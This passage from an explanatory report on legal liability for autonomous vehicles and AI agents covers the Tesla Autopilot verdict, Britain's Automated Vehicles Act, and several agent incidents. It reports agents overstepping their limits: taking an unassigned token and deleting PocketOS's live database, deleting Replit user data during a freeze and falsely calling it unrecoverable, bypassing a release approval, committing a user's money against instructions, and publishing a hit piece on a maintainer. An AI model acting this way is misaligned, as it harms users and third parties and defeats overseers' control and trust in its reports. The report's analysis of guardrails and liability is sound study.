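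The claim relied on product liability, so the jury considered more than how careless Tesla had been. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that the design and release of Autopilot had helped make McGee's inattention possible. This is close to the NTSB's criticism of Uber. A company that relies on human attention may be held responsible for a design that makes attention less likely, even when the inattentive person is also at fault.

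The verdict may still be overturned or reduced. The trial judge refused to overturn it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The appeal was pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, had joined other groups in asking the court to reject a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The attorneys general of the three states also want the court to throw out the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be about $128 million if the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensation.

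### Britain decides in advance

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility before a car goes on the road, whereas a jury divides it years after a crash. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) describes three stages. Type approval checks the vehicle against technical standards, authorisation checks that it can drive safely and legally without a driver, and regulators continue to supervise it in use.

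The law firm HFW explains that, to gain authorisation, a car must be able to drive without needing someone to monitor it and be ready to step in immediately. Uber's test car would have failed because the company's safety plan depended on such a person.

Every authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or the company that wrote its driving software. That company is responsible for how the car drives. If its cars start running red lights, the regulator can fine it, order it to fix the problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The company also commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information the regulator needs.

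The Act calls the person in the driver's seat the "user-in-charge". SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* quotes part of the definition, which covers someone who is in a position to control the vehicle "but is not controlling it". The user-in-charge cannot be guilty of offences that arise from the way the car drives itself, such as speeding, but still has other duties, such as insuring the car.

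The car can end this immunity by issuing a transition demand, a signal for the user-in-charge to take control within a set period. The period must be long enough for the person to get ready. The car must keep driving safely in the meantime and deal safely with the situation if nobody responds. The immunity ends when the period does, whether or not the person has taken over. A user-in-charge therefore has to stay awake and fit to drive but does not have to watch the road. This is much more realistic than what Uber demanded of Vasquez, although someone who has not been paying attention still needs time to understand the traffic.

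The immunity covers criminal charges and does not determine who pays an injured pedestrian. Under the earlier Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer generally has to pay if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. The pedestrian does not have to prove that a company was careless, which is much of the difficulty for a victim of an AI agent.

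Most of the 2024 Act's scheme is not yet in operation. The government still has to settle a statement of safety principles, which it will use to decide whether a car can be authorised. It published a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), for consultation in June 2026. According to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the draft contains ten principles and the consultation closed on September 9. Net Zero Compare, a website that summarises regulations, gives 2027 as the transport department's target for implementing the full Act.

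### The careful human as a benchmark

The Act requires the principles to be designed to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer overall than they would be without such cars. The human-driver benchmark is familiar because British law already defines careless driving as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver. It also suits driving well because drivers all do the same kind of task and pass the same kind of test, and governments have decades of records on how often they crash.

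A system with a good overall record can still have a serious defect. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car. Uber's car hit something in only two, a bent bollard and a parked car, and a driver had taken over before the second. Uber's software made no provision for people crossing in the middle of a block, which any careful driver knows they sometimes do, yet someone looking only at those figures might have thought it drove carefully. A regulator would have to test how the software handles particular situations as well as count crashes.

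AI agents do too many kinds of tasks for any single careful human to provide the standard, and they have no equivalent of crashes per mile. Courts could adapt their approach to professionals, whom they judge by the skill the task requires. Someone who performs surgery has to meet the standard of a competent surgeon, whatever their usual job. A court could likewise compare an agent's deletion of a database with what a careful database administrator would have done, and its contract edits with a careful lawyer's.

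This would work best after an accident, when everyone knows which act caused the harm. Even then, it would answer only part of the negligence question, because the defendant is a company, not the agent. In Tempe, Uber's software performed worse than a careful driver would have. But Uber expected its experimental software to make mistakes, and its own carelessness was in how it prepared for them. An agent's failure to match a careful human is therefore useful evidence, but a claimant would still have to show what the company should have done differently.

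Some acts also have no sensible human comparison. Nobody could trade by hand as fast as Knight's router, so there is no point in asking how a careful trader would have done it. It is more useful to ask what limits a careful person would have put on the router.

The benchmark can be applied before release only if the task is limited. Uber's software would switch on only along routes the company had already mapped, and a British authorisation specifies where and in what circumstances a car may drive itself. Similarly, the provider of an agent that can only issue refunds of up to $100 could give the same thousand requests to the agent and to experienced clerks, then compare how often they made mistakes and how bad the worst ones were. If the provider later gave the agent access to customers' bank details, those results would no longer show that it was as careful as a clerk.

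## The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database

In April 2026, a coding agent found a credential that nobody had meant to give it and used it to delete PocketOS's live data. PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Cursor supplied the agent, Anthropic supplied its model, and Railway hosted the data. Railway and PocketOS's founder both published detailed accounts, so it is fairly clear which company controlled each thing that went wrong.

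### Nine seconds

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to Friday, April 24. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. A credential there did not match, and the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers.

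To do that, it needed an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a program to give commands to a service. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed storage to be deleted. The agent sent a single command, and nine seconds later the volume that held PocketOS's live database was gone. Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old.

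On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced on Sunday that the data had been recovered. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team had restored the backups within 30 minutes after he contacted Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that the company also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, but that the deletion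 had made the backups look unavailable on screen. PocketOS and its customers therefore lost about two days even though a usable copy existed throughout.

### Four failures and the parties behind them

Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and left the question of Anthropic's responsibility for a later article. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a fully permissioned token and used an old route into Railway's system that lacked the usual delay on deletions. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

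| Failure | Who controlled it | Relevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| The token could delete storage as well as edit domains | Railway designed the tokens; PocketOS created this one and left it in a readable file | Crane says Railway offered no narrower tokens; Railway says it did |
| One command deleted live data at once, with no confirmation | Railway | Railway's dashboard delayed the same deletion by 48 hours |
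| The backups were in the same volume as the data | Railway designed them; PocketOS had no recent copy elsewhere | Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups |
| The agent took a credential it had no instruction to use and deleted data without being asked | Anthropic trained the model; Cursor supplied instructions and guardrails; PocketOS added its own rules | Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands |

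Both sides are partly right about the token. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace or one project, and a project token can be limited to a single environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. But these options limit where a token works more than what it can do there. If PocketOS needed the token for its live domains, even a project token would have needed access to the live environment, and it could probably have deleted the storage there too. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens made the broadest one the easiest to get.

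The agent's conduct is harder to assess. When Crane asked for an explanation, it listed rules it had broken, which many headlines called a confession. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted because, as Live Science points out, models generate such statements from patterns in their training data and the conversation, and may apologise to please the user. The one operating rule it quoted forbade destructive "git commands", but git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a volume on Railway is not a git command. A careful person would have seen that the reason for the rule applied even more strongly to a database, but Cursor could argue that the rule's wording did not cover this case. Cursor would have more trouble explaining its advertised guardrails, which it said could stop actions that might destroy live systems.

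Anthropic could hardly call the behaviour unforeseeable. Its February 2026 system card (a report on a model's testing) recorded an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", though not enough to change the company's assessment that the model could be released. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a more specific finding, the "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" in internal use. In one test, according to The American Bazaar, the model used someone else's token for GitHub, a site where developers store code. Publishing these findings was part of taking reasonable care, but it also meant that Cursor and PocketOS could have known, two months before the deletion, that this model sometimes took credentials it came across.

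### Limits that do not depend on the model

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Railway's server checked that the token sent with the agent's command was genuine and that it permitted the deletion. The command passed because the token covered everything in the account. If the token had permitted only changes to domains, the server would have rejected the deletion, whatever the agent's reason for requesting it.

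A token left in a file is also available to any program that can read the file, long after the job it was made for. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that agents hold no long-lived secrets and that a separate service issue a short-lived credential for each operation. Railway's newer connection for agents does part of this. The customer signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach, and the agent gets short-lived tokens that are not stored on disk. An agent can still misuse a tool it is allowed to use, so Abdelwahab goes too far in writing that an agent with a fixed set of tools cannot go rogue.

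Deciding which permissions a task requires takes work, and busy people tend to grant too many. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a system called CapScope that automates the decision. Before the coding agent starts, a separate model call predicts which files and commands the task will need, using only the user's request and a list of the project's files. CapScope then checks every tool call against those permissions. For a repair in staging, the prediction would probably have left out both the unrelated file and a direct command to Railway.

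CapScope was designed to counter prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. PocketOS had no attacker, but the check would work the same way. Its weak point is the predicted list, which blocks useful work if it is too short and permits harm if it is too long. *Threat Landscape* adds that runtime checks have to cover network access and tokens for remote services, or an agent can do damage through them.

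Separating test and live systems limits the damage when permissions are wrong. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the separation failed because a token the agent could access also worked on the live system. A stricter setup keeps the live system in a separate account and all of its credentials out of the test environment. That costs more and slows developers down, since someone has to move each finished change to the live system.

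The simplest remedy in this case was delayed deletion, in which the server disconnects a volume on command but keeps the data for a set period so the owner can undo the deletion. Railway's dashboard already gave people 48 hours to do this. Its API, which programs use, erased the data immediately, but Railway has since added the same delay there.

A delay helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. PocketOS would have noticed within minutes, but a company might not miss an old archive for months. Many actions also cannot be undone. A deployer can hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, and a shop may refund a payment, but nobody can take back a customer list once a competitor has seen it. Irreversible actions are therefore the best candidates for an approval step, which can also serve as evidence of what the user authorised. Crane wants an approval step that an agent cannot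 complete by itself, such as a text message to a person, because an agent can type "DELETE" into a confirmation box.

### Why a written rule is weaker

Crane calls the instructions in an agent's prompt "advisory, not enforcing". A language model generates text by assigning probabilities to what could come next, so a rule in the prompt can make a forbidden command less likely but not impossible. A permission check is ordinary code that refuses the command every time.

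Small failure rates matter because agents make so many decisions. If a model breaks a rule with probability p each time the rule applies, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one breach in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the model breaks the rule once in every 10,000 decisions on average and faces 200 such decisions a day, the chance that it will break the rule at least once in 50 days is about 63 per cent. This assumes that failures are independent, which is unlikely. They probably cluster in unusual situations, such as when a credential suddenly stops working, so a test on ordinary tasks may underestimate how often the model breaks the rule.

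Limits outside the model can also fail. IMDA's working group heard about an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to approve the release. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way to release the fix without him. The approval requirement covered only one of the routes into the live system. Written rules are also still needed for things no permission system can express, such as being tactful with a grieving customer. Brinsa (2026) observes in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* that PocketOS's agent broke its written rules but never exceeded its access, and access usually determines how much damage an agent can do.

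Written rules had failed to prevent a similar deletion nine months earlier. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for software founders, with an agent from Replit, a platform that creates software from users' descriptions. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database during a "code and action freeze". SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executives' records and more than 1,196 company profiles, and says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters not to change anything. The test and live versions of the app shared one database. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he recovered it himself. SFist (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive offered a refund and promised to separate test databases from live ones. Replit's documentation now describes a separate production database for each published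 app. Because Replit supplied both the agent and the database arrangement, Lemkin would have found it much easier than PocketOS to identify who controlled what.

### The Hand formula with numbers

Nobody has published a financial estimate of PocketOS's loss, so this example of Learned Hand's test, B < P × L, uses invented figures. Suppose a small software company could isolate its live system and keep a daily copy with another provider for $5,000 a year (B), an agent has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the live data in any year (P), and the loss would be $1 million (L). The expected loss is then $10,000 a year. If the precautions would prevent all of it, a company that doesn't take them is negligent under the test.

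| Yearly probability (P) | Expected yearly loss (P × L) | Does the formula require the $5,000 precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | Yes |
| 1% | $10,000 | Yes |
| 0.5% | $5,000 | Exactly at the limit |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | No |

A precaution that prevented the whole loss would be worth its cost if P were above B/L, or 0.5 per cent. At a probability of 1 per cent, a precaution that prevented only 40 per cent of the loss would save $4,000 a year on average, too little to justify spending $5,000.

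Nobody knows whether the true probability is nearer to 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent. Crane lists several earlier cases of Cursor's agents deleting things, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Such reports show that agents do this, but they can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody has counted the agents that had similar access and did no harm. With delayed deletion, Railway could count how often customers cancel deletions that agents have ordered, which would at least measure the mistakes that customers notice.

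Until better figures are available, a court can more safely apply the formula to precautions so cheap that the exact value of P hardly matters. If choosing a narrower token takes $50 of an employee's time, the formula requires it if it has more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing a $1 million loss. Even without statistics, a claimant could probably persuade a court that the chance was higher than that.

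The formula also supports precautions by whoever can protect many people at once. Suppose Railway could add the delay for $100,000 and had 10,000 customers, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of losing $50,000. The expected loss is $50 per customer but $500,000 in total, so Railway should add the delay even though no single customer would pay for it. Railway announced that it had added the delay four days after the deletion, which suggests that the real burden was small. American federal courts generally do not accept a later repair as proof of negligence, but they may admit it to show that the repair was feasible if the defendant denies that.

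### The customer's own carelessness

If PocketOS sued Railway or Cursor for negligence, the defendant would argue that PocketOS had been careless too. Courts call this contributory or comparative negligence, and in most places it reduces the damages in proportion to the claimant's share of the fault. If the loss were $100,000 and a court put 40 per cent of the fault on PocketOS, it would recover $60,000. In many American states, claimants recover nothing if they were more than half at fault, and in a few, any fault at all bars recovery.

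PocketOS left a powerful token where its agent could read it and had no recent backup outside Railway, although the documentation disclosed the risk. In PocketOS's favour, Railway gave no clear warning of how much the token could do, and Cursor advertised protection against this kind of damage. PocketOS had also chosen a leading model and written safety rules, roughly as the vendors advised.

*Carroll Towing* suggests treating these two mistakes differently. The barge owner in that case bore part of the loss from the sinking but none from the collision, which an attendant could not have prevented. A recent backup elsewhere would have shortened PocketOS's outage but not prevented the deletion, so its absence should reduce only the part of the company's claim for the extra downtime. The careless handling of the token contributed to the deletion and could reduce the whole claim.

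The standard of care also depends on the customer. IMDA's group suggested that, for agents sold to the general public, a court might expect the customer to do only what a "reasonable non-technical user" would do. That would help many of Replit's customers, who may not know that test and live systems can share a database. PocketOS, however, is a software company, so a court would expect it to understand tokens and backups.

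The rental firms had no control over either. PocketOS's carelessness would not count against them, and would give them another company to claim from. But they lost only money and time, and courts in England and many American states restrict negligence claims for financial loss without injury or damage to physical property. PocketOS could rely on its contracts with Railway and Cursor, subject to any disclaimers in them. A rental firm that lost a Saturday's bookings had no contract with either company, and might do better to claim under its contract with PocketOS.

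## The agent that agreed to a sponsorship at Davos

In January 2026, an AI agent promised 24,000 Swiss francs of its user's money while he slept. It only sent messages, and did not take a credential or delete anything as PocketOS's agent had. Whether the user owed the money depends on when the law treats an agent's act as its user's own.

### Two agents that went too far

Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a tiny technology company in San Francisco, wanted to speak at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of business leaders and politicians in Davos, Switzerland. One evening he asked an agent to arrange it and went to bed. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times story from March, describes how the agent looked up people connected with the event and sent them text messages. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, it secured a speaking slot, but it also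 agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing about $31,000, against Heyneman's original instructions. He told the organisers he could not pay, and they threatened to bar him. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 just to attend.

The agent ran on Tasklet, a product of the San Francisco company Shortwave. Its founder, Andrew Lee, told the Times that people should let a bot draft any number of emails but check them before it sends any. In CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, he adds that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. "Get me a slot" and "don't pay for one" conflict if the slots are for sale, but a careful human assistant would have noticed the conflict and asked the user about it in the morning.

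A month later, another agent harmed someone who had never used it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. In a post quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026), he explains that any new code must have a human behind it who understands the changes. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request. The agent then wrote a blog post of about 1,100 words. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent replied to Shambaugh with a link to the post, which accused him of prejudice.

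The agent's user later came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces Shambaugh's account of what the user told him. The user had instructed the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog often about its work. When it mentioned comments from maintainers, the user usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The user denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The user left the agent running for six days afterwards. A file describing the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down". The agent could edit that file, and the user did not know when the line had appeared.

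Shambaugh gives 75 per cent odds that the agent acted without direction, 20 per cent that the user directed the attack, and 5 per cent that a human wrote the post. These are a victim's estimates about an anonymous person, but the activity records support the first explanation. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), the agent published the post eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity.

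### Actual and apparent authority

The Davos dispute is about a contract. Under agency law, one person (the principal) can give another (the agent) the power to make contracts for them. Actual authority covers what the principal has agreed to, in words or by implication. Asking an assistant to arrange a dinner implies permission to book a table, but not to hire the whole restaurant. Heyneman's request implied permission to fix a time for coffee but, on his account, not to agree to a sponsorship.

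Apparent authority protects an outsider who reasonably believes, because of the principal's own words or conduct, that an agent has authority. The contract then binds the principal even if the agent broke private instructions. A company that makes someone its purchasing manager has to honour that person's ordinary purchases, even those above a limit known only inside the company. An agent cannot create this authority just by claiming it.

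Software fits these rules only by analogy. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it, even if it malfunctions in ways that person did not expect. This may be harsher on users than agency law. If the text messages were Heyneman's own, like a letter he typed, his private instructions would hardly matter, because a court would ask how a reasonable recipient would have understood the messages.

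On either approach, much depends on whether the businessman knew he was texting with software, which is unclear from the published accounts. If he didn't know, he had good reason to think Heyneman had agreed. If he did, he might have doubted that the bot had authority to commit $31,000 overnight, and he could have checked with a single message to Heyneman. Nobody took the dispute to court, and Swiss law might have governed it.

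Courts have been readier to hold companies to what their chatbots tell customers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce similarly thinks that, under English law, a person who presents a chatbot as communicating on their behalf could be liable for its false statements. This resembles apparent authority, but it concerns false statements, and Whittaker notes that the Taskforce's statement does not cover how AI forms contracts.

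### Quoine v B2C2

The leading case on contracts made by software comes from Singapore. B2C2, a trading firm, ran a program that traded on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside prices, and its list of orders thinned out. The exchange's software then began closing the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, buying ether with their bitcoin at whatever price was offered. B2C2's program had fallen back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. It sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

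In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake. A contract can fail because of one side's mistake if the other side knew about it, but here two programs had made the trades and no person was watching. Four of the five judges in Singapore's Court of Appeal looked to the state of mind of B2C2's programmer, because the program was deterministic (it always gave the same output for the same input) and so had no knowledge of its own. They asked whether the programmer, from writing the program until the trade, knew that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept that price and meant to take advantage. He had chosen the price as a safeguard in case the market data ran short. The majority also considered that the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange worked, not about the terms of the trades, and upheld the contracts.

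Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. In his view, Quoine could cancel the trades because an honest and reasonable trader, on learning of them, would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's method works poorly for AI agents because it requires a programmer who settled the terms in advance. The model's developer had trained a general-purpose system, Shortwave had added tools, and Heyneman had typed a request, but none of them had settled on 24,000 francs. Mance's test requires only the deal and its circumstances, so a court could apply it even to a deal between two AI agents. But it covers only glaring errors. A sponsorship at Davos for 24,000 francs does not look like one, so the businessman would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. The test also makes completed trades less certain, which matters a great deal on an exchange.

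Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, a contract can form through an "electronic agent" even if no individual reviewed what it did, so being asleep when the agent agreed to the sponsorship would not have been a defence.

### Employers, frolics and software

Shambaugh had no contract with anyone, so his claim would be for a wrong, probably defamation (publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation). If a human employee had written the post, Shambaugh could have tried to make the employer pay through vicarious liability, which covers wrongs committed in the course of the job. In the English case *Joel v Morison* (1834), the judge said an employer is liable for accidents a cart driver causes on a detour while on the employer's business, but not for those he causes while on "a frolic of his own".

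Blogging was part of the agent's job, so the attack could count as a detour. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce does not reach that question, because vicarious liability requires a wrong by a legal person, which the agent is not. To extend the rule to AI, courts would first have to decide what counts as a wrong by software.

The Taskforce identifies one situation in which care in using the AI is no defence, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. Someone who owes a "non-delegable" duty, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely or an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work, cannot discharge it by handing the work to someone else. If AI causes the harm that such a duty exists to prevent, the hospital or employer will probably have to pay, but nobody owed Shambaugh a duty of this kind.

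For defamation, the Taskforce asks whether a person "participated in, or authorised" the publication. It considers this more likely if the person reviews the AI's output by hand or uses the AI to publish in the course of business. The agent's user did neither, although they had told it to blog often. This test gives users a reason not to read the posts, since reading them makes liability more likely. Negligence gives them a reason to read the posts, since failing to do so may itself be careless. In the United States, a private person suing for defamation generally has to prove at least negligence, and "dont ask me" would be useful evidence. The six days also matter, because English courts can treat someone who knowingly leaves another's defamatory notice on display as having published it.

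### Yao's framework

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes dividing responsibility by asking who planned the harmful step. The idea comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who describes people acting together as fitting their plans around one another's. Yao argues that AI agents imitate this by splitting goals into steps and adjusting to feedback, without real commitment to a shared plan. Users therefore trust them as they would a partner and check their work less.

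A court would first find the harmful step in the agent's log, then ask four questions. Did a human set an overall goal? Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions? Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example because it was irreversible, affected a third party or had legal consequences? The court would use the answers to place the step in one of these categories.

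| Interaction | Who plans | Nearest existing rule | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The user directs every step | Product defects and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| Joint planning, carried out by the agent | The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Client and independent contractor | The company that left the agent unconstrained, and perhaps a user who knowingly gave it broad powers |
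| Joint planning, carried out by a person | The agent recommends and the person acts | Professional relying on a consultant | The person who did not check, or the company that hid the uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift | The agent substitutes a goal of its own | Employee on a frolic | The developer, under strict product liability |

Yao's example of a person carrying out an agent's plan is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which New York lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. In the Davos case, Heyneman and the agent planned jointly, and the agent carried out the plan. Heyneman wanted access to Davos, and the sponsorship was a way to get it. A client is generally not liable for an independent contractor's methods, so Yao would place responsibility mainly on whoever let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step.

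This analysis confuses any debt Heyneman owed for the sponsorship with any debt Shortwave owed him. The independent-contractor rule concerns injuries to strangers. In contract, an independent contractor can still bind a client, as an auctioneer does when selling someone's house. The law of authority decides whether Heyneman owed the sponsorship fee, while Yao's approach may help decide whether he could recover money from Shortwave.

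The attack on Shambaugh is harder to classify. Yao treats it as joint planning when the user set the task, something closer to drift when the agent wrote the post, and a failure to seek confirmation when the agent published it. But Shambaugh thinks the post was meant to shame him into accepting the code. If so, it was a means to the user's goal, and under Yao's second question the writing was joint planning too. If the agent had instead adopted revenge as a new goal, the writing was drift and the user would owe nothing for it, even though the post and the victim were the same. The log may not show which goal the agent had, because an agent's stated reasons are no stronger as evidence here than they were in the PocketOS case.

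Releasing the user completely also seems too generous, given how firmly this user discouraged questions. The developer may be hard to find, because the agent ran on OpenClaw, which is free, open-source software, and the user switched between models from several companies so that none had all the information. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the Taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more a system does without human input. But Whittaker reports that the Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is usually not liable for uses it could not foresee.

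### The "Reasonable Agent" standard

Yao derives from this framework a four-part standard of care for companies that build agents. An agent must describe any high-risk action and obtain confirmation before taking it. It must show how certain its advice is and where the information came from. It must periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goals, for instance through permissions that expire or a separate program that evaluates its progress. The company must also keep tamper-evident logs, and any gaps count against whoever controlled the logging.

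A court can check whether these features exist without judging the model itself. Yao wants agents to ask for approval before they run risky commands, as coding agents already do, and before they promise money or publish claims about a person.

The first requirement would probably have been enough at Davos. The agent could have sent "Agree to pay 24,000 francs?" to Heyneman's phone and waited until morning for an answer, a delay of a few hours. But the software would have to recognise a commitment written in ordinary prose. A payment tool receives an amount, but a message like "Great, count us in" can commit a user without one. Either another program has to judge which messages are promises, and it will sometimes be wrong, or the user has to approve every message, as Lee suggests.

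Even when users must approve every message, they may barely read them. If an agent drafts 60 messages overnight and its user approves them in five minutes, the user spends an average of five seconds on each. Yao acknowledges that users may start ignoring the prompts, and that nobody has yet tested the standard for this problem. Asking only about messages that mention money or make a promise would reduce the number of prompts, but would rely more on the program that identifies those messages.

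Agents that run for days pose another problem, since permission given at setup may have little to do with what the agent is doing by the third night. Yao proposes renewing permissions during the run. A daily renewal could easily have missed the attack on Shambaugh, which came eight hours into the agent's run. A confirmation step for posts about named people would have caught it, if the user had left it on.

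### What an approval proves

An approval step also creates evidence. The other side of a deal can use it to show that the user authorised the commitment, and either the user or the company behind the agent can use it to show which risks the user accepted. The strength of that evidence depends on what the user saw on the screen. A click on "Allow this agent to send messages" shows consent to sending messages, but it is very weak evidence that the user agreed to a sponsorship.

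Yao treats switching an agent to autonomous mode in the same way. If the choice was informed, specific and proportionate to the risk, it may reduce what the user can recover, but it does not excuse a design that treats "send replies autonomously" as permission to invent accusations. The Taskforce's example of contributory negligence also depends on what the user knew. According to Mishcon de Reya, someone who follows an AI's driving route knowing that it leads through avoidable hazards would probably lose part of their damages.

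Contract law is stricter, because people are usually bound by what they sign even if they have not read it. A careless click could therefore bind a user to a contract with a seller but do little to excuse the company whose prompt was unclear. Neither a click nor an autonomous mode affects the rights of someone like Shambaugh, who agreed to nothing.

### Loyalty, care and confidentiality in the AI AGENT Act

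Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on July 21, 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes it as pending before the Senate's commerce committee. The bill would give users of large online platforms the right to send an agent in their place, and platforms would have to admit registered agents on fair terms. In return, agents, and in effect their providers, would owe the user duties like those of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, who must put another person's interests first.

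Loyalty means following the user's instructions and expectations rather than favouring the provider's interests. A shopping agent could not steer its user to a more expensive shop that pays the provider a commission. Care means the skill and diligence of an ordinarily prudent person, including avoiding foreseeable harm. Confidentiality means protecting the user's data and not using it for advertising or profiling. Agents would also have to keep records that others can audit in real time. Providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove them from the register, and breaches could bring civil penalties calculated per user.

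Users could not waive these duties, so a provider could not escape the duty of care by having them tick a box at setup. That would partly address the worry about people who approve everything. An agent that agreed to a sponsorship against its user's instructions would probably breach both loyalty and care, but only if the Forum's organisers counted as a covered platform. Because the duties protect the user, they would not help Shambaugh.

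The bill also leaves open when an agent can legally bind its user, and who bears the loss when the agent exceeds its authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that produces a far more expensive booking than the user expected. Registration could make the user's position worse. Senator Mark Warner's office, in its summary *AI AGENT Act*, wants agents to make clear to websites that they have valid authorization. A seller shown that authorization has a better argument that it reasonably trusted the agent, even if the user had authorized only a cheap room. For now, private companies offer some protection. CBS News reports that American Express has announced it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by the errors of certain agents.

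### A recorded mandate

A written record of what the agent may do could settle some of these disputes in advance. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical protocols can show that a system gave an agent access, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They propose registering each agent to an identified person or company and attaching a machine-readable legal document to it. Software would check the agent's actions against that document as it worked, and the owner could revoke the authority. Heyneman's document might have allowed the agent to arrange meetings and accept unpaid speaking slots, but not to agree to anything that cost money.

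Such a mandate would be good evidence in a dispute between Heyneman and Shortwave. Against the Swiss businessman, it would help only if he had seen it or should have checked it, because a private limit does not defeat apparent authority. If checking a register before dealing with an agent became normal practice, a seller who skipped the check could no longer claim to have acted reasonably. Until then, the user bears much of the risk. Blycha and colleagues say the limits of their framework include participants outside it and liability that remains under the common law.

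A mandate cannot reduce what a user owes to someone the agent defames, because two parties cannot sign away a third person's rights. Shambaugh could still have learned from a register whom to sue. The person who ran MJ Rathbun remains anonymous, and Shambaugh has called for rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners.

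## OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face and the California lawsuit

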